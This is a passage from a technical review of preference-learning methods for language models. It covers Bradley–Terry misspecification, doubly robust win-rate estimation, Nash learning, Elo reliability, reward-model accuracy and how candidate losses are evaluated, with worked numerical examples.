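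Learning the link does not help when the policy class is too limited. The one-parameter policy for D, E and F can express only two orders, and with ten times as many D–F comparisons, the profiled version still ranks D above E, as DPO does. Kallus notes that when the class lacks the best policy, each version converges to its own best approximation, and these approximations may differ.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies the profiled idea to ranking players. The method fits ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, finds the best increasing curve for them, refits the scores with that curve, and repeats. On A, B and C, it reaches the learned link in the table after one curve update.

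The table also shows that the curve can be flat, so two players with different scores may have a predicted 50% chance against each other. Yamasaki treats this as a genuine tie and recommends ranking players by their average predicted win rate instead of their scores. A tie is a fair description of A and B because the majority between them is slim, but the average still ranks B first.

In simulations with a heavy-tailed link, the method usually predicted unseen results better than the Bradley–Terry model, but too many rounds of updating led to overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number by cross-validation. The method improved predictions for a season of English football and one of American baseball mainly when there was little training data, and more widely for a season of men's tennis with 457 players. Yamasaki attributes the gains with little data to overfitting by the Bradley–Terry model,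 not to a wrong link, so only the tennis results point towards misspecification. The method's fitted curve can also reach exactly 0, and a single upset in the test data then makes the logarithmic loss infinite.

### Estimating a win rate in two ways

A developer who doubts that scores exist can choose an objective that does not require them. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a policy to win as often as possible against the reference policy, here the policy that generated the responses in the data. IPO has the same objective. They add an estimator of the win rate that can tolerate either of two mistakes, but not both.

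One simple estimate uses a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$ to predict the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$. The developer samples responses from the new policy $\pi$ and averages their predicted chances of being chosen over the recorded responses. The estimate is wrong if $\hat g$ is wrong. Another simple estimate reweights the votes, so that a response twice as likely under $\pi$ as under the reference policy counts double. This requires no preference model, but the developer must know how likely the reference policy was to produce each response, which is difficult if the responses came from several models.

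For a record with responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if $Y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, and let $w = \pi/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the developer's estimate of the reference policy. The doubly robust estimate averages

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_a)\big] \;+\; \frac12\big[w(Y_1)-w(Y_2)\big]\big[Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big]$$

over the records. The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second uses the votes to correct it, and averages to zero if the model is right. Because both responses come independently from the reference policy, the expected error of the sum is

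$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)\big(g(y,y')-\hat g(y,y')\big)\right],$$

where $g$ is the true choice probability. One factor is zero when the reference policy is right and the other when the preference model is right, so either is enough.

For example, a policy that always gives response A might have a true win rate of 55% against a uniform reference policy, counting even odds against another copy of A. If the preference model never saw A compared with C and gives A a 92% chance of winning that pair, it predicts a win rate of 65.6%. With the right reference probabilities, the correction averages −10.6 percentage points and restores 55%. If the developer believes that the reference policy produces A half the time instead of a third, the correction is only −7.0 points and the estimate is 58.6%, which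 still removes most of the error even though the preference model and the reference probabilities are both wrong.

The correction is not always necessary. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry model trained on these pairs gives A a 43% chance against B and a 72% chance against C, both wrong. The errors cancel because fitted wins equal observed wins, so the model still predicts the correct 55%. Double robustness helps mainly when the preference model is too limited or comes from other data.

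Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a trained policy whose true win rate they knew was 68.1%. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using a model that had not been fine-tuned. The estimator's error was large only when both were wrong, and then it hardly fell beyond 800 records.

Training maximises the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty, with a cap on the ratio $w$, which can become very large for long responses. The cap makes training more stable but weakens the correction for the responses that the new policy favours most. Judged by GPT-4o on summaries of Reddit posts, the trained policy won 65.0% of comparisons with robust DPO and 98.5% with IPO. IPO has the same target, so a gap that large is probably due largely to how the runs were set up. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the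 method did best with a preference model that does not assume Bradley–Terry. With a Bradley–Terry model, it beat two-stage training 57% of the time but only matched DPO.

A policy with a higher win rate can have a lower average reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose policy A always scores 1 point above the reference policy, while policy B scores 10 points above the reference a fifth of the time and equals it otherwise. B's average advantage is 2 points, twice A's, but B wins only 60% of comparisons against the reference, while A wins 73%.

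### Pairwise models and games

The last step is to give up scores entirely. A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. It can reproduce all three probabilities for A, B and C. Because it can fit each pair separately, how often each pair is compared does not affect what it learns with unlimited data, as long as every pair appears and the network is flexible enough. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* presents this as an advantage when developers collect data in several rounds, since they can keep the old model and add to it. With limited data or a less flexible network, the comparison counts still affect what the model learns.

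But pairwise probabilities alone do not identify the best response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that models with a link function rule out preference cycles, and that game theory offers a goal that allows them. Two players each choose a policy, and each wants its responses to beat the other's:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. If one response beats each of the others by majority, as A does against B and C, the equilibrium policy always produces it.

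If majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium mixes responses. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, three equally common types of people produce a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3, and the equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. If one type is three percentage points rarer, the mixture shifts to about 35%, 35% and 30%, whereas a policy that maximises Bradley–Terry scores would always give the same response. In practice the difference is smaller, because a KL penalty makes the score-based policy also mix responses with nearly equal scores.

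The KL penalty changes the game as well. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it guarantees a single equilibrium. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, this equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ over } \pi)/\tau}.$$

The policy appears on both sides because each response is compared with responses from the policy itself. The table shows the solution for A, B and C with a uniform reference policy.

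| $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 40% | 23% |

When the penalty is strong, the policy still produces C often, and B gains because it beats C so easily. A and B are equally likely at a $\tau$ of about 0.23, where C makes up a seventh of the output. A developer who chooses this method to respect majorities therefore has to keep the penalty weaker than that.

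The new target also does not measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the 70/30 population, the response wins 51.4% of the votes, so without a penalty the equilibrium always produces it, although it lowers average utility. The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for Nash learning limits this harm but does not rule it out.

Pairwise models take more computation to use. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 16 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120. Training also needs an opponent. Older methods for solving games play against an average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. When the policy is a simple table of probabilities, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$.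 With $\tau = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes about 8,000 updates.

In the paper's text summarisation experiments, judged by PaLM 2 Large, the policy trained in two stages with a reward model beat the starting policy 99.0% of the time, and the best Nash-MD policy beat it 98.2% of the time. But the Nash-MD policy won 59.8% of direct comparisons between the two. A win rate against one weak opponent can therefore be a poor guide to how strong policies compare with each other.

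The difference should not be credited entirely to the game. The paper warns that the comparison is not fair, because the two methods used different learned models and nobody tuned the settings carefully. One of its results supports this warning. A policy trained only to beat the starting policy did so 94.3% of the time, but every policy trained for another goal beat the starting policy more often.

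## Comparing candidate losses when data are limited

A loss that relies on fewer assumptions about how people choose usually requires estimating more from the data. With unlimited votes, the extra estimation doesn't reduce accuracy, but on a real dataset a loss built on the wrong choice model can still give the more accurate answer.

### When the wrong model wins

The average squared error of an estimate $\hat\theta$ of a target $\theta$ is its squared bias plus its variance:

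$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta).$$

Misspecification causes bias that more comparisons do not remove. Variance comes from sampling noise and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Suppose a wrong model has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of $4/n$ after $n$ comparisons, while a right model has no bias and a variance of $9/n$. The wrong model then has the lower mean squared error until $n$ reaches 500.

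| Comparisons | Squared error, wrong model | Squared error, right model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |

The wrong model has the lower mean squared error with fewer than 500 comparisons, since $0.01+4/n$ equals $9/n$ at $n=500$. In general, the errors are equal when the number of comparisons is the difference between the variance constants (here 5) divided by the squared bias, so halving the bias raises that number to 2,000.

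The wrong model can keep its advantage for much longer if the unbiased method converges slowly. The sign estimator's error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so its squared error shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. If the right model's squared error were $9/n^{2/3}$, the wrong model would have lower error until about 26,400 comparisons. The constant also matters, since a method with the same slow rate whose squared error equalled $9/n$ at 100 comparisons would overtake the wrong model at about 2,070.

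Suppose a developer splits $n$ votes equally among the three pairs formed by A, B and C, and wants the share of annotators who prefer A to C. Counting the A–C votes gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of $0.72/n$. The fitted Bradley–Terry probability also uses the votes on the other two pairs, which lowers the variance to about $0.44/n$, but it has a bias of 0.12. That bias is so large that, by these large-sample formulas, the Bradley–Terry estimate is better only below about 18 votes. In the college-admissions example, the bias for general advice over small talk is only 0.009, and the Bradley–Terry estimate is better up to about 2,400 votes.

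Wills and colleagues prove a similar result for the logistic loss. With limited data, their upper bound on the excess loss includes additional sampling terms that shrink as votes accumulate. For A, B and C, with scores limited to between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, one of these terms alone stays above the triangle-curl term of 0.037 nats until there are about 25,000 comparisons. Because the bound is worst-case, misspecification probably becomes the larger problem with far fewer comparisons.

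### Elo ratings under misspecification

Elo ratings are an online way to fit Bradley–Terry scores. After each game, the system adds $\eta(o-p)$ to one player's rating and subtracts it from the other's, where $o$ is that first player's result, $p$ is their predicted chance of winning and $\eta$ is a step size. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) test Elo on eight datasets that they find do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

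Their main test fits ratings to half the games, then adds both players' ratings to a Bradley–Terry model of the other half. If the model holds, adding them should not improve the fit by more than chance. The test rejected the model in six datasets. It did not reject the model for Chatbot Arena or the card game Hearthstone until the researchers replaced the ratings with features that can represent cycles.

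The six rejections are weaker evidence than they look. A Bradley–Terry model's own scores can account for the difference between the added ratings, so only their sum is new. But the researchers had randomly swapped the order of the players in each game, so the sum cannot improve the expected fit, whatever the true choice probabilities. The large test statistics probably have another cause, such as fits that stopped before reaching the minimum.

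Another test adds each player's running rating from earlier games. It rejected the model in all eight datasets with a large step size and in six with a small one. The test mainly detects players whose strength changes over time, so the study gives stronger evidence against fixed strengths than against the Bradley–Terry formula at any one moment. However, Bakshi and colleagues found departures from the formula between related models in the Arena.

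Tang, Wang and Jin then had several systems predict each game before its result was known. Elo2k gives each player eight numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. The pairwise system keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table shows average log-loss for five of the datasets. Lower is better, and predicting a 50% chance for every game scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
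|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo does best when each player has few games. The researchers explain this by splitting a system's total loss into the loss of the best fixed model in hindsight, which measures misspecification, and the regret, the extra loss from learning that model along the way. Elo is gradient descent on a convex loss, so with suitable step sizes its average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ players and $T$ games, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and players change. Elo2k has no such guarantee because its loss is not convex.

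The bound is too loose to explain the table. With the paper's constants, it allows an average regret of about 4 nats for tennis, several times the loss from predicting every game at 50%. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 would take about nine million games per player.

The simulations are more convincing because the researchers know the Bradley–Terry model is wrong there. With 100,000 games among 1,000 players, Elo predicted well despite the misfit. With the same number of games among 100 players, a richer system could do better if its best possible fit was better. In the real datasets, regret outweighed the richer systems' benefits when there were fewer than about 1,000 games per player. Chatbot Arena has far more than that, but the best Elo2k fit is barely better than the best Elo fit, so the extra data brings no benefit.

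A preference dataset with one vote on each of three pairs per prompt has only one comparison per response. That is a strong reason not to fit a separate probability to every pair. The ratio is less informative about a neural reward model, which shares parameters across prompts, so the number of responses is a poor measure of how much the model has to learn.

In the simulations, accurate predictions usually came with correct pairwise rankings, but Elo can still rank players in the wrong order with any amount of data. Tang, Wang and Jin give an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, in which a better player does at least as well against every opponent as a worse one. Only four pairs meet. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%. With player 5 at 0, the ratings converge to 4.60 for player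 3 and 0.89 for player 2, although player 2 would win 60% of games between them. The intervals for the two ratings from 10,000 simulated games are far apart, which would give high confidence in the wrong order. The four pairs form no loop, so Elo can fit all their win rates exactly, and the error doesn't show up in the loss.

### Margin, connectivity and which pairs to label

Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how quickly a reward model learns to rank responses. A pair's margin is the difference between its true scores. A model can reverse the pair only if its error in the score gap is at least as large as the margin. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores of the responses that matter. For two candidate score functions $f$ and $g$, with $\Delta$ denoting a score gap on a compared pair, it is

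$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f-g)}.$$

The numerator is an average over the pairs that annotators compare, and the denominator is a variance over the responses the developer wants to rank. When $\lambda$ is small, two score functions can agree on almost every compared pair and still differ greatly on those responses.

If the true scores exist and the model can express them, the mean squared error of the fitted gaps is at most a term $C_n$, which shrinks as data grow, divided by $\lambda$. The share of pairs with an error of at least $k$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$. So, up to a constant $D$,

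$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(\text{margin} \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda} \qquad \text{for every } k>0.$$

Halving all the margins has the same effect on this bound as cutting connectivity to a quarter.

For three freely scored responses that matter equally, $\lambda$ is 3 when all pairs are compared equally often, 1.5 when A and C are never compared, and 0.75 when A and B are compared ten times as often as either other pair. The last design made the logistic loss rank A first, in line with the majority, but it leaves C's score poorly determined.

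In simulations with 16 responses, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order improved accuracy when data were scarce. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped when the margins were large, but not when they were small, because the errors were still larger than the margins.

A developer should therefore spend part of the labelling budget on pairs that link otherwise separate groups of responses, and avoid pairing good answers only with terrible ones or only with near-equals. Once the links are strong, close pairs mainly need more votes. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to do, since nobody knows the margins before learning the scores. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, changing the pairs also changes what the scores converge to.

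### Naming the target and simulating votes

A fair comparison of losses needs a target chosen before anyone sees the results. A simple way to check whether the people responsible for the model agree on a target is to show them a complete table of true choice probabilities, such as the one for A, B and C, and ask which response should win. If some choose A and others B, they haven't agreed on a target, and no experiment can settle which loss is better.

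The next step is to simulate votes from several processes that violate the Bradley–Terry model but have a known right answer. Useful cases include pairs that differ in difficulty, a constant rate of random answers, and a majority with a mild preference facing a minority with a strong one. Tang, Wang and Jin also provide simple constructions, including one in which the better player wins 60% of games regardless of the gap between the players. Simulated datasets should have the same number of votes, pairs and annotators as the real one, since the method that performs best with a million votes may not do so with ten thousand.

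The table shows such a test for the running example, using a normal approximation. It gives the chance that each method ranks A above B, counting ties as half.

| Votes per pair | Logistic loss, all three pairs | Majority of A–B votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 62% |
| 100 | 4% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99.9% |

The logistic loss gets worse with more data if the target is the majority order, which is the clearest bad result possible in a simulation. If the target is instead the average win rate, B should come first, and the logistic loss is right 96% of the time with 100 votes per pair. It is also a bad result if a loss performs best only on data generated by the process it assumes. This might happen with robust DPO, which assumes that votes are flipped at a constant rate, if every simulation flipped them that way.

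### Refitting with different comparison counts

The developer should then refit each loss to the real votes with different weights on the pairs. One set should weight all pairs equally, and another should match the responses that the trained policy is likely to produce. The result is bad if the best response changes, as with A and B in the running example, and sampling noise cannot explain the change.

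The policy's own responses matter because training moves the policy away from the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a small two-dimensional experiment in which a reward model ranked the initial policy's outputs accurately but became less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Three rounds of reweighting the data towards the current policy and retraining the reward model brought the policy close to the optimum.

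### Log-loss, signs and calibration

Log-loss on held-out votes measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, but it combines several kinds of error in one score, and differences between candidates can be tiny. For A, B and C with equal counts, the best logistic fit, which puts B first, has a log-loss only 0.005 nats lower than a tie between A and B. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 3,300 independent held-out votes. If a new held-out sample changes which candidate has the lowest log-loss, the developer has too few votes to choose by log-loss.

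Pair signs show whether the model agrees with the majority. Checking them requires several votes per pair, because a single vote often goes against the majority. In the running example, the logistic fit predicts 65.0% of single votes correctly, but a developer could not tell whether that was good without knowing that the highest possible accuracy is 68.3%. A loss is suspect if it improves log-loss but reverses clear majorities.

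Calibration means that responses with a predicted 75% chance of winning win about 75% of the time. An overall check can miss large errors. The fitted model gives A a 72% chance of beating C and B a 78% chance, but the true probabilities are 60% and 90%. The predictions and the true probabilities both average 75%, so a plot that groups predictions between 70% and 80% would show perfect calibration. The errors appear only if the developer checks different kinds of pairs separately, such as near-copies and unrelated answers, or pairs with and without long answers.

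### Why preference accuracy is not enough

Even a model that passes these checks may train a poor policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a trained language model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% after adjusting for length. The researchers calculate that perfect training would have given an unadjusted score of 90% to 100%, depending on $\beta$.

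Much of this is due to the reference policy. If it makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one, DPO corrects the order only when its loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69, and with $\beta=0.1$ it must fall to 0.31 for $c=10$ and to 0.007 for $c=50$. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's preference data with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest.

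Low ranking accuracy does not always mean that training failed, because even a perfectly trained policy can give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one if the reference policy strongly favoured the rejected response.

The same study's win-rate results are more worrying. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, which is the share of the model's answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline's. After the model had moved far from the reference policy, the win rate declined even though ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. A developer who watched only the held-out preference data would have kept training. Wills and colleagues point out that the preferred response in a pair can become more likely relative to the other while both become less likely, and that the policy may then produce something that appears in no pair.

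Separate reward models have a related problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training raises a response's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the current average. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

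In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with closely bunched scores improved the true reward much more slowly than models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the initial policy's outputs correctly. The spread of the rewards correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the initial policy's outputs correlated at −0.28. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the one built to be accurate with closely bunched scores, so the negative correlation is unlikely to hold in general. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because an inaccurate reward model eventually leads the policy towards bad responses.

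How much accuracy matters also depends on how the developer uses the scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the best of 16 answers, and benchmark accuracy correlated with the results at 0.87. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 produced similarly good policies. Some higher-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

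*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) explains why some ranking errors do little harm. If a bad response is overrated but still scores below the policy's average, training makes it less likely. Underrating a mediocre response can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre response started out more likely than the best one, training on the true rewards first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response, and progress stalled. Training with a reward of −1 for the mediocre response moved the policy directly toward the best one.

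The researchers therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that leave every rejected response below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better across 13 reward models and four policies, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The "true" reward came from another reward model, so the measure could agree more or less closely with people's judgments.

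### Measuring the trained policy

The last step is to train a policy with each candidate loss and compare the policy's own responses with the target. Each loss needs the same data and amount of compute, several random seeds, and its own search over $\beta$, because a difference in scale can otherwise look like an advantage of the loss. If the best-performing loss changes with the seed, the results don't show that one loss is better than the others.

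The rewards are worth checking before training finishes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test set but gave almost identical rewards to all four answers in each of the eight groups examined. Training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose rewards varied more, produced a better policy.

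A more serious failure is a training reward that rises while the target falls. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a run in which the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while a separate reference rating fell from 803 to 502. Stopping at the highest training reward would have produced a policy with a much lower reference rating.

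If the target is a win rate, new annotators should compare the policies' answers directly. A small advantage takes many votes to confirm. If one policy wins 52% of direct comparisons, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 4,900 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. If the target is average utility, the developer needs a measure of how much each answer helps or harms each person, such as whether a student who needed a grant found out about it. More votes will not be enough, because the response in the 70/30 example would win 51.4% of them and still leave people worse off on average.
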